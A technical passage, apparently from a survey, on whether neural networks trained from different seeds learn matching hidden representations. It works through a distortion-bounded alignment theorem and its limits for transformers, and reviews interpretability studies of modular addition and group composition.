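and the same holds for r′. If L = 0.1, the later layers can stretch a small distance by at most 10% and shrink it by at most 9%. If L = 0, they preserve small distances exactly.

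The theorem states that some rigid motion U satisfies

‖h(x) − U(h′(x))‖ ≤ c · √(2L + L²) · Δ

for every input, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero. Δ is the diameter of the hidden space, meaning the largest distance between any two of its vectors. The constant c depends only on the number of dimensions.

Three further conditions apply. The later layers must be smooth and injective, so different hidden vectors always give different outputs. The hidden vectors must fill a convex region, so every point on the straight line between two of them is also a hidden vector. The two hidden layers must have the same number of dimensions, because otherwise no rigid motion could map one onto the other.

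### How the proof works

Because r′ is injective, one can undo it. Define

T(u) = r′⁻¹(r(u)).

Equal outputs then imply T(h(x)) = h′(x), so T maps one network's hidden states to the other's. T applies r and then the inverse of r′. Each of these changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so T changes them by a factor of at most (1 + L)².

Convexity extends this limit from small distances to large ones. The line between two hidden vectors consists of tiny steps, and T stretches each step by a factor of at most (1 + L)². The same argument for the inverse of T limits how much T can shrink a distance. Since (1 + L)² − 1 = 2L + L², T changes no distance by more than (2L + L²)Δ.

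The last step uses a 2001 theorem by Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä. If a map changes distances by at most mΔ, some rigid motion stays within c√m · Δ of it everywhere. Setting m = 2L + L² gives the result.

Because of the square root, the bound allows points to move much farther than a small change in their distances might suggest. If three points lie in a row, one unit apart, and the middle one moves sideways by 0.1, its distance to each neighbour grows only from 1 to 1.005. The movement is twenty times as large as the change in distance. Thin shapes like this row allow the most movement, so the bound may be too pessimistic for a region that is wide in every direction.

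The proof doesn't depend on the depth of the hidden layer. If the conditions held for layer 3 of one network and layer 7 of another, those two layers would have to match. This is plausible because the conditions greatly restrict what the later layers can do. In a transformer, the hidden layer and the last layer have the same number of dimensions, so later layers with L = 0 can only perform a rigid motion, and later layers with a very small L compute almost nothing. Networks whose output has more dimensions than the hidden layer have more freedom, because they can bend the hidden space without stretching it, like rolling up a sheet of paper.

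### How small the distortion must be

Nelson and colleagues calculate that c is about 18.8 in three dimensions, which gives the following bounds.

| L | Largest error the theorem allows, in diameters |
| --- | --- |
| 0.000014 | 0.10 |
| 0.0014 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 |

The theorem guarantees an error below a tenth of the diameter only if the later layers preserve small distances to within about 0.0014%. At L = 0.01, it rules nothing out, because shifting one hidden space until a single point matches already keeps every error within about two diameters.

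The bound gets weaker as the number of dimensions grows. In ten dimensions, the recursive formula that the paper quotes for c gives at least 3,900, and the same guarantee would need L below about 0.0000000003. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions. However, the formula only gives a value of c large enough for the bound to hold, and a sharper proof might show that a much smaller value is enough.

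Nelson and colleagues do not test L directly. They point to evidence that common techniques, such as weight decay and residual connections, push networks towards "dynamical isometry", in which the network stretches small steps by a factor close to 1 in every direction. But these factors would have to be extremely close to 1 for the bound to be useful. If they ranged from 0.9 to 1.1, L would be about 0.11 and the bound in three dimensions would be nine diameters. The theorem proves that the hidden layer becomes fixed as the distortion goes to zero, but it gives no useful guarantee at realistic levels of distortion.

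### The gap for language models

The proof requires the two networks' outputs to be exactly equal. This is reasonable for a masked autoencoder, a network that reconstructs the missing parts of an image. It outputs pixel values, and the squared error is lowest only when it predicts the average of the values each missing pixel could have, so all optimal networks give the same output.

For language models and classifiers, Nelson and colleagues use the last-layer representation as the output. But Roeder and colleagues proved that equal probabilities determine this layer only up to an invertible linear map. In their proof for language models, Nelson and colleagues cite that result and then apply the theorem about rigid motions, without giving an argument for the step between them.

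The two photograph classifiers from the earlier example show that the step fails. If we treat the last layer itself as the hidden layer, r does nothing and L = 0. The theorem would then require the two networks' representations to match perfectly up to a rigid motion, which preserves distances. The networks give equal probabilities, but their representations of the two photographs are 2.2 units apart in one network, at (1, 2) and (3, 1), and 4.0 units apart in the other, at (2, 1) and (6, ½).

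In general, the map between the hidden spaces is now r′⁻¹(A⁻¹r(u)), and A⁻¹ can stretch distances by any amount. One possible repair weakens the conclusion from a rigid motion to a linear map, with an error that depends on A. This version is correct when L = 0, because composing two rigid motions with a linear map gives a linear map plus a shift.

Another repair uses the logits as the output, shifted so that each input's logits sum to zero. The probabilities determine these shifted logits exactly, and the theorem about rigid motions then applies. But r now includes the unembedding matrix, which must also preserve distances almost perfectly, and ordinary training doesn't require that.

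### The other conditions in a transformer

A transformer's final normalisation conflicts with the theorem's conditions. It divides each vector by its root mean square, so a vector and its double come out almost the same. The results differ only because of a small constant, often 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. With a constant of 0.00001, normalisation shrinks the distance between a vector with a root mean square of 1 and its double by a factor of about 270,000, so L must be at least that large. A convex region that is thick in every direction always contains pairs of vectors that differ only in length. If all the vectors had the same length, they would lie on a sphere, which isn't convex.

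Text creates a more basic problem with convexity. There are finitely many prompts up to any given length, so the hidden vectors are separate points, and the point halfway between two of them is usually not a hidden vector. The proof uses convexity to go from small distances to large ones. Without it, T could preserve the distances inside each cluster of points and still rearrange the clusters, much as separately trained image classifiers put their classes in different orders.

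*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position of a transformer. The proof assumes smooth activation functions such as GELU, random starting weights and finitely many steps of gradient descent. For any two prompts, the squared distance between the vectors is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, so if one choice of weights separates the prompts, almost all choices do. The paper also proves that gradient descent almost surely never moves the weights to values where the two vectors coincide.

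They then compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several language models and found no collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to each hidden layer, except where two prompts collide for all weights. For example, before the first attention layer, "red car" and "blue car" have the same vector at the last position, because no information has yet moved from the first word to the second.

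But injectivity on prompts is much weaker than injectivity on every vector in a convex region. Similarly, the 2026 paper *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* explains that transformers are invertible on restricted inputs but not on arbitrary ones.

Injectivity on prompts also doesn't show whether two networks agree. If each network gives every prompt its own vector, one can always map the first network's vectors to the second's by looking up which prompt each vector came from. Such a map exists even between networks with completely different outputs, so what matters is whether the map is simple.

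The distances between hidden vectors also change a great deal with depth. The table gives the smallest distance Nikolaou and colleagues found between the vectors of any two of 100,000 prompts.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

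These figures don't measure L, because the closest pair may differ from layer to layer. Von Strauss attributes most of the growth in such distances to the vectors getting longer, and finds that the separation stays roughly constant relative to their average length. But uniform growth still counts as distortion under the theorem, so if the later layers doubled every distance, L would be at least 1, even though rescaling is harmless for most comparisons.

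### What Nelson and colleagues measured

Their most direct test used autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. The networks compressed images of handwritten digits into two numbers, which were the hidden layer being compared. The weight matrices preserved lengths, so nearly all the distortion came from the activation function, leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a factor α and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network is linear when α = 1 and an ordinary ReLU network when α = 0.

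Nelson and colleagues trained ten pairs of autoencoders at each of six values of α and excluded 11 of the 60 pairs because they converged poorly. As α approached 1, both the estimated L and the error remaining after the best rigid motion fell. Separate models for each digit showed a similar pattern.

This supports the predicted trend but not the size of the bound. At α = 0.9, the decoder's L could be as large as 0.37, and the theorem's error bound would then be more than five diameters. Changing α also changed how nonlinear the network was, not just L. At α = 1, agreement has a simpler explanation. The best linear autoencoder with length-preserving weights keeps the two directions in which the images vary most, which already fixes the hidden layer up to a rotation.

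They also compared pairs of pretrained models: two seeds of the small language model Pythia-160M, two pairs of masked autoencoders, and two ResNet-18 image classifiers. The table gives the average error after each kind of alignment, as a fraction of the diameter. The rigid alignment also allowed uniform scaling.

| Models | Layer compared | Reorder and flip coordinates | Rigid | Linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
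| Pythia-160M | Last layer | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | Hidden layer, averaged over image patches | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | Hidden layer, averaged over image patches | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 | Last layer | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Only the masked autoencoder experiments test the theorem on a hidden layer. The Pythia and ResNet comparisons concern the last layer, which the older theorem already covers, so the paper reports no measurements of an intermediate layer in a language model.

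For the masked autoencoders, a linear map leaves less than half as much error as a rigid one. Some of this improvement is automatic, because linear maps include rigid ones and Nelson and colleagues fitted and tested each map on the same data. But the hidden layers may also differ by more than a rigid motion. The errors are hard to judge on their own, because a few distant points can enlarge the diameter and make an ordinary mismatch look small.

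The paper also tries to remove the remaining rotation with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for the axes along which the coordinates are most statistically independent. If both networks have one clear set of such axes, ICA should leave only their order and signs undecided. For Pythia, ICA closed 25% of the gap between reordering coordinates and the best rigid alignment. For one pair of masked autoencoders, it closed 59% without using any matched examples to find the axes.

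### Information for later positions

So far, r has been a function of one hidden vector. In a transformer, the prediction at a position also depends on the hidden vectors at earlier positions, because the remaining attention layers can read from them. A function that represents the later layers must therefore take the vectors at all positions as input, which multiplies the number of input dimensions by the length of the text.

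Through attention, an earlier layer at one position can also hold information used for predictions at later positions. The last layer at that position only has to predict the next token, so it doesn't have to contain this information, and two networks could store it in different places.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) study this using small artificial languages. Each language comes from a source that emits tokens as it moves between hidden states. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to those states after seeing the tokens so far.

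One source repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Suppose an observer starts at an unknown point in the pattern and sees either "01" or "10".

| Tokens seen | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the token after that is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 01 | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 75% |

After "01", the next token is a random bit and the one after it is a 0. After "10", the sequence may be at either of two points in the pattern. The best prediction of the next token is the same after "01" as after "10", but the belief states differ, and so do the predictions one step later.

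Shai and colleagues trained transformers on two other sources and used linear regression to look for the belief states in the residual stream. The belief states of one source, Mess3, form a fractal, and the regression recovered its shape from the final layer. Shuffling the belief states among the inputs destroyed the match. Different belief states give different next-token predictions in Mess3, so the final layer must represent them differently.

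The other source, RRXOR, emits two random bits followed by their XOR, then starts again. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. The regression recovered these states from the vectors of all layers joined together, but not from the final layer or any other single layer. Distances between the recovered states correlated strongly with distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95) and much less with distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The joined vector is several times as long as a single layer's, which may explain part of the regression's success.

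The theorem's injectivity condition fails when later layers erase a difference present in an earlier one. When the diversity condition holds, two texts with exactly the same next-token probabilities must have the same last-layer representation. If a hidden layer keeps two such texts apart to help with later predictions, the later layers have to merge their representations. Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies that a real language model almost never merges them exactly, but even a near-merger makes L very large.

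A recurrent network must keep this information in its current state, because it has no other memory of the past, but a transformer can attend to earlier positions again and recompute what it needs. Shai and colleagues therefore only hypothesize that the best possible next-token prediction requires the belief state to be present across the layers at each position, though not in any particular layer.

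Even then, the outputs wouldn't determine how the network represents the information. Shai and colleagues describe a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand in 2024. It solves the RRXOR task perfectly, but its belief states are not linearly readable. A trained network can therefore make the same predictions as this one and still differ in whether its belief states are linearly readable. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether their networks use the belief states they found by regression.

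### Reading predictions from earlier layers

In many language models, one can read a rough version of the final prediction from an earlier layer, which might suggest that the last layer constrains the earlier ones. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia et al., 2026) describes several "lenses" for this. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding directly to an intermediate residual stream. The tuned lens first applies a linear map and a shift, trained separately for each layer to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final output distribution.

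The logit lens can work because each block adds its result to the residual stream, so early and late layers share the same coordinates. But later blocks can cancel or overwrite what earlier blocks added. In GPT-2 Small, Pettyjohn and colleagues found that trained lenses had an average KL divergence from the final distribution of 0.54 across the 12 layers and about 0.04 at the last layer. The earliest layers were the hardest to read.

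A trained lens may also predict something that the model has not yet computed. If an early layer contains the words "capital of France", a lens might learn to output "Paris" even though the model doesn't retrieve the name until several layers later. The Jacobian lens instead measures how small changes in a hidden vector affect the model's output on average. Pettyjohn and colleagues report that its developers observed tuned lenses skipping ahead to answers the model had not yet computed. In their own experiments, the components where a behaviour was easiest to read were not always the ones where an intervention changed it most.

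The lenses are not unique. Pettyjohn and colleagues restricted some to a simple, low-rank correction of the hidden vector. The KL divergence of these lenses at the final layer was within 7% of the unrestricted lens's. Cutting the unrestricted lens down to the same rank after training raised its divergence by 54%, so the restricted lenses had learned a different map with nearly the same predictions.

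A lens also doesn't show information that its map and the unembedding remove, including information that matters only for later tokens. Shai and colleagues cite a study in which predictions of tokens further ahead were most accurate when made from the middle layers. This suggests that the residual stream carries more of this information there than at the end.

Lenses could support one exact comparison between networks. A lens output has the same softmax form as the model's own output, with the translated and normalised hidden vector in place of f(x). Suppose two networks have equal final outputs, and their lenses at layer 5 also give equal probabilities for every text. If the diversity condition holds, their translated vectors at layer 5 differ only by a linear map. This map is the same matrix A that relates the last layers, because A depends only on the unembeddings. But equal final outputs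 don't guarantee equal lens outputs at layer 5, so the second assumption would need separate evidence.

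## Which frequencies and group representations each training run learns

The theorems leave the hidden layers of real networks largely undetermined, so checking whether two networks match inside requires examining their internal computations. Researchers have done this for networks trained from many random seeds on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, the modulus. With p = 7, for instance, 4 + 6 gives 3. The networks use the same general method but differ in the details.

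### Addition by rotation

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113. They trained each network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the networks eventually answered the rest correctly too. The researchers worked out from the weights and activations that the networks turn addition into rotation.

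Each number a becomes an angle, 2πka/p, where the whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go once around a circle in order. With k = 2, they go around twice. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and sums above 112 wrap around because a full turn leads back to the start.

Writing w for 2πk/p, the algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
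2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these numbers to get the cosine and sine of w(a + b). For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights combine the results with cos(wc) and sin(wc) to get cos(w(a + b − c)).
4. The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the results.

The logit of c is therefore

Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

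where the sum runs over the network's frequencies and αₖ is the weight of frequency k. When c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1.

A single frequency would rank the right answer first, but only by a small margin. With frequency k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. With k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so its two cosines sum to about 0.01, while the right answer's sum to 2. Further frequencies lower the scores of other wrong answers that would otherwise come close.

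In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, five frequencies explained 95% of the variance of the logits. Removing all the other frequencies from the logits cut the loss by 70%, while removing any one of the five raised it considerably.

### What changes from seed to seed

A modulus of 113 allows 56 different frequencies, because k and 113 − k give the same cosine. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in their seeds.

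| Run | Frequencies | Test loss (× 10⁻⁷) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.41 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.10 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 |

The five runs have nearly the same losses, but no two share more than one frequency, and only 31, 42 and 52 appear in two runs. That makes three matches among the ten pairs of runs, close to the 2.8 expected if each run had drawn its frequencies at random. All five networks had memorised their training pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data, but they learned to answer new pairs at different times.

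Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis with two-layer transformers, other moduli and other amounts of training data. All the networks that generalised after training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, used some version of the algorithm, with two to five frequencies. When dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, replaced weight decay, the networks that generalised used five to nine frequencies, so the number depends partly on the training method.

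Five runs are too few to show whether some frequencies are more common than others. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to add modulo 59, which allows 29 frequencies. Most networks used three to five, and the frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all 29. These transformers had fixed attention and computed the sum by a variant of the method above, but they used frequencies in the same way. The seed also determined which 80% of the pairs a network trained on, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the training data.

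### Same answers, different probabilities

Training runs that learn different frequencies are consistent with the theorem about last layers. They all give the right answer and have different representations, but their logits also differ. Suppose one network adds modulo 7 using only frequency 1 and another uses only frequency 2. Their logits for 4 + 6 are as follows, up to a common scale.

| Answer | Logit with k = 1 | Logit with k = 2 |
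| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (correct) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| 1 and 5 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 0 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 |

Both networks rank the correct answer first for this pair and every other, but the runners-up are 2 and 4 in the first network and 0 and 6 in the second. If both networks multiply these logits by 10, each gives the correct answer a probability of 95.6%. The first network then gives the answer 2 a probability of 2.2%, while the second gives it about 0.0005%.

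The two networks therefore have the same top answers but different output distributions, so the theorem, which requires equal distributions, does not apply to them. Their last layers are as different as possible by the usual measure, mean canonical correlation. This correlation is zero because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the whole addition table.

The same reasoning applies to the five networks with modulus 113, as far as the cosine formula describes them. Two networks give equal probabilities only if, for each pair of inputs, their logits differ by a constant across outputs. No weighted sum of waves with frequencies 40, 44 and 53 can equal a sum of waves with frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31 plus a constant.

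The output distributions can still be extremely close. Multiplying the logits of the two modulus-7 networks by 50 instead of 10 reduces the KL divergence between their outputs from 0.37 to less than 0.000001, while the correlation between their last layers stays at zero. This is an instance of the construction by Nielsen and colleagues in which the second network shuffles the first one's unembeddings, here by doubling every label modulo 7. The KL divergence between the trained networks with a test loss of 0.0000002 is probably also close to zero.

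### From frequencies to matrices

Modular addition is one example of composing the elements of a group. A group is a set of operations in which each operation can be undone, and doing one after another always gives an operation in the set. Another group is S₅, the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to take two elements, a and b, and output their composition, ab.

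They describe an algorithm that works for any finite group and includes addition by rotation as a special case. It uses a representation ρ, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices matches composing elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). An irreducible representation is one that doesn't split into smaller ones. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
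2. The hidden layer computes their product, ρ(ab).
3. The output weights contain ρ(c⁻¹) for every possible answer c, where c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c. The logit of c is the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the sum of the entries on its diagonal.

If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ undoes ab, so the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace of any matrix in the representation. In modular addition, ρ(a) is the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates the plane by 2πka/p, and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), the same cosine as before. So each frequency of modular addition is an irreducible representation, and a network can use several and add their traces.

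The irreducible representations of S₅ differ more from one another than frequencies do. The simplest useful one, "sign", assigns 1 to a reordering made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. Alone, it can only narrow the answer down to 60 of the 120 elements. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, and its trace is the number of objects that stay in place, minus 1. The logit of c therefore increases with the number of positions where c agrees with the right answer. The "standard-sign" representation multiplies the standard matrices by the sign.

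| How c differs from the right answer | Trace, standard | Trace, standard-sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No difference | 4 | 4 |
| Two objects swapped | 2 | −2 |
| Three objects moved in a cycle | 1 | 1 |
| Three moved in a cycle, the other two swapped | −1 | 1 |
| Five moved in a cycle | −1 | −1 |
| Any other difference | 0 | 0 |

As with frequencies, both representations rank the right answer first but order the wrong answers differently.

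The S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed in most detail had 128 hidden neurons, of which 119 used the standard representation, seven used the sign representation, and two were never active. The network learned the sign representation after about 250 passes through the data and the standard one only after about 50,000. The traces of the two representations together explained 85% of the variance of the logits.

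### Seven groups and fifty seeds

To test universality, Chughtai and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks with one hidden layer on seven groups, with four seeds each. For the two cyclic groups, the task was modular addition. Two other groups consisted of the symmetries of a regular polygon, and the remaining three consisted of reorderings of five or six objects.

In each setting, the representations that a network used explained on average at least 93% of the variance of its embeddings and output weights. When all terms except those the algorithm predicts were removed, the loss stayed below 0.1 in every setting except transformers adding modulo 118, where it rose from almost zero to 0.26. Guessing would give a loss of about 4.8. The algorithm therefore explains most of what these networks do, though not equally well for every group.

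They also trained the simpler network with 50 random seeds on S₅, which has six nontrivial irreducible representations. The networks learned the sign and standard representations most often. They learned standard-sign and two five-dimensional representations less often, and never learned the six-dimensional one. Most networks used two representations, typically sign and standard, but some used more.

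Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the results support weak universality and count against strong universality. All the networks use circuits from one family, which has one circuit for each irreducible representation. But networks trained from different seeds differ in which representations they learn, how many, and in what order.

The choice doesn't follow any simple rule the researchers tried. They expected networks to learn representations with at most four dimensions, but five-dimensional ones were common. They also expected networks to learn the two four-dimensional representations, standard and standard-sign, equally often. Networks learned standard more often, even though standard-sign performs better for the same total weight size. The table of traces shows why it performs better: the best wrong answer scores 1 with standard-sign and 2 with standard, so the right answer leads by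 3 instead of 2. Adding half of the sign's trace to the standard trace also widens the lead to 3, which may partly explain why those two so often occur together.

### How a neuron ends up with one frequency

Individual neurons in these networks tend to specialise in a single frequency. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, 433 of the 512 neurons each have one frequency that explains more than 85% of their variance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens by studying networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, trained on the complete addition table modulo 23.

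A neuron has 23 incoming weights, one for each input number, and 23 outgoing weights, one for each answer. Any list of 23 numbers is the sum of a constant and 11 waves, one for each frequency. Each wave has a size and a phase, which is the position of its peaks. The weights start out random and contain all 11 frequencies, but by the end of training almost all of each neuron's weight is in a single frequency.

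The theory replaces ReLU with squaring, which makes the calculation manageable. Suppose the incoming weights contain a wave with phase φ, and the outgoing weights contain a wave of the same frequency with phase ψ. Squaring doubles the angle, so the neuron's activation contains the term cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). Multiplying it by the outgoing wave, cos(wc + ψ), contributes a term proportional to

cos(w(a + b − c) + 2φ − ψ)

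to the logit of c. This term peaks at the right answer only if ψ = 2φ. The difference D = 2φ − ψ therefore measures how badly the two layers are misaligned. Training makes a wave grow at a rate that depends on cos D, so aligned waves grow fastest. It also turns the phases at a rate that depends on sin D, until D reaches zero.

As long as all the weights are small, the frequencies don't affect one another, so the outcome depends on which one grows fastest. Larger waves have an advantage because each layer's growth depends on the size of the waves. In a simplified example, two aligned waves start at sizes 0.010 and 0.008, and each grows at a rate equal to the square of its size. After 99 units of time, the first has reached 1 and the second only 0.038, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.25 to 26.

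He et al. prove that the winning frequency is the one with the largest initial size and the smallest initial misalignment. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine the winner before training begins.

The proof covers squaring and small starting weights, but most of the experiments used ReLU. One test suggests that the choice between squaring and ReLU matters little. Replacing ReLU with squaring in a trained network left accuracy at 100%, whereas replacing it with cubing reduced accuracy to 3.6%, about chance. The predicted alignment also appears in transformers. Yip and colleagues examined 100 of their networks in which every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides. In 78 of them, the output phases closely followed twice the input phases at every frequency the network used.

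*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), a later paper by the same team (He, Wang and colleagues), extends the result to every finite group. It again considers networks with one hidden layer and a squaring activation, trained on the complete table. With probability one over the random starting weights, each neuron converges to a single nontrivial irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate. The theorem describes an early stage of training, in which the neurons' weights change direction but not overall size.

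For groups in which the order of composition doesn't matter, as in modular addition, the theory also predicts that a given neuron is equally likely to learn any of the nontrivial representations. The representation that dominates the neuron at the start of training almost surely remains dominant, while the others shrink exponentially. The paper has no such result for groups like S₅, where order matters.

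### Why a prime modulus has no preferred frequency

A symmetry of the task implies, without any analysis of training, that all frequencies are equally likely. For example, when p = 7, doubling every number modulo 7 turns 1 into 2 and 4 into 1. If a + b = c, then 2a + 2b = 2c, so the addition table is the same after this relabelling. But a wave with frequency 1 in the new labels has frequency 2 in the old ones. For any prime modulus, multiplying the labels by a suitable number turns any frequency into any other.

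The starting weights and training pairs are both drawn at random, without regard to labels, so each frequency has the same chance of appearing in the trained network. This agrees with the even spread over 151 seeds. Strong universality, in the sense that every seed learns the same set of frequencies, could hold here only if every seed learned all of them, because the shared set would have to stay the same under every relabelling and no other nonempty set does.

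Other groups have fewer such symmetries. When the modulus is 118, frequency 59 only distinguishes odd numbers from even ones, and no relabelling turns it into frequency 1. In S₅, no relabelling that preserves the group turns the sign representation into the standard one. Training runs can then learn some representations more often than others, as happened across the 50 seeds on S₅.

How the numbers are encoded can also favour some frequencies. Most experiments encode a number as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which contains every frequency in equal strength. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) instead encodes the number a by shifting a template, a fixed list of p numbers, by a places. The network receives the shifted copies for a and b and must output the copy shifted by a + b. The template can contain some frequencies more strongly than others.

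Their theory predicts that a network with very small starting weights learns the frequencies one at a time, from strongest to weakest. A neuron grows faster when its output correlates more strongly with the remaining error. For each frequency, the highest possible correlation is proportional to the cube of the frequency's strength, because the frequency enters through both inputs and the target. Once a group of neurons has fitted the strongest frequency, the error no longer contains it, and the network learns the next strongest.

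Kunin and colleagues tested this with a modulus of 20 and a template containing frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. A network with 18 neurons learned them in that order, and a simulation of the theory closely matched its training. In this setting, the data determine which frequencies the network learns and when, so both should be the same for almost every seed. The theory uses squared error and neurons with a squaring activation, and part of it assumes that all the neurons for one frequency become active together.

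### How many frequencies survive

He and colleagues found that wide networks trained on the complete table modulo 23 use all 11 frequencies. This would happen if the frequencies competed independently within each neuron. With 512 neurons, each frequency would win about 47 on average, and the chance that any frequency wins none would be negligible.

If every frequency has the same number of neurons and their phases are evenly spread, the logit of c is proportional to

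−1 + (p/2)[c = a + b] + (p/4)[c = 2a] + (p/4)[c = 2b],

where each bracket equals 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 4 + 6 modulo 7, this gives 2.5 for the right answer, 0.75 for 1 and 5, and −1 for the rest. The smaller peaks arise because a neuron's response also depends on the difference between a and b.

The formula contains no individual frequencies or phases, so two wide networks that satisfy its conditions have the same logits up to scale and rank even the wrong answers in the same order. By the theorem about last layers, the part of the last layer that affects the logits must then be the same up to a linear map. The neurons can still differ; for example, a neuron with frequency 3 in one network may have frequency 8 in the other. Real networks satisfy the formula's conditions only approximately.

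Independent competitions don't explain why the transformers with modulus 113 used only three to five of the 56 possible frequencies. Each had 512 neurons in its MLP layer, about nine per frequency, so independent choices would almost certainly have covered all 56. Independent competitions also don't explain the S₅ network in which 119 of 128 neurons used the same representation.

The neurons in those networks must have influenced one another, or training must have eliminated most of the initial winners. Unlike He and colleagues' networks, the transformers use the same learned embedding for all their neurons and were trained with strong weight decay on less than a third of the table. Any of these differences could matter. Architecture also seems to matter, since Chughtai and colleagues found that transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the simpler networks, despite having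 more parameters.

In He and colleagues' networks, for a fixed number of neurons, covering all frequencies with evenly spread phases produced the largest gap between the right answer and the wrong ones, so using few frequencies isn't necessarily better.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, asks for the probability that a network trained on a given group learns each possible set of irreducible representations, as a function of the network's width and the strength of weight decay. The June theorem gives the probabilities for a single neuron when the group is commutative, but it doesn't include weight decay or determine which representations remain in the network as a whole.

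## When two networks count as running the same algorithm

Networks trained on modular addition from different seeds use the same formula with different frequencies. They run the same algorithm if the frequency counts as a constant, but different algorithms if it is part of the procedure. The same question arises for ordinary software. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the example of gradient descent, the usual method for training networks. Adam is a version of gradient descent that has its own rule for step size and also requires a learning rate. Two programs that run Adam with different learning rates share an algorithm at one level of detail but not at a finer one.

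### Levels of detail

Four levels matter for the disputes about small networks.

| Level | What has to match |
| --- | --- |
| Input–output map | The answer to every input |
| Intermediate variables | The quantities computed along the way, and how they depend on one another |
| Formula | The equation for each quantity, apart from constants such as the frequency |
| Components | The part of the network that computes each quantity, such as an attention layer |

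One program can compute x² − y² by squaring both numbers and subtracting, and another by finding x + y and x − y and multiplying them. The two programs have the same input–output map but different intermediate variables.

Finding a variable in a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation through interventions, using a theory called causal abstraction. A map τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The network implements the algorithm if, for every permitted intervention i,

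τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i).

Whether the second program implements the first depends on which translations are allowed. In the second program, both stored numbers depend on both x and y, so neither corresponds to x². But half their sum is x and half their difference is y. If τ may recombine the stored numbers, we can change half their sum to x′ and keep half their difference at y. The output becomes x′² − y², just as if we had replaced x² with x′² in the first program, so the second program implements the first by this standard.

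### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Some had normal attention. In others, attention was fixed to weight every position equally, so it could only add vectors together. Both kinds usually placed the inputs a and b on circles but seemed to combine them differently.

The researchers call the rotation algorithm the "clock". It multiplies the coordinates of the two points. With w = 2πk/p as before, the logit of c for one frequency is

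cos(w(a + b − c)).

The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The line's angle is half the angle of the sum, so the network has to double it. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The logit of c is then approximately

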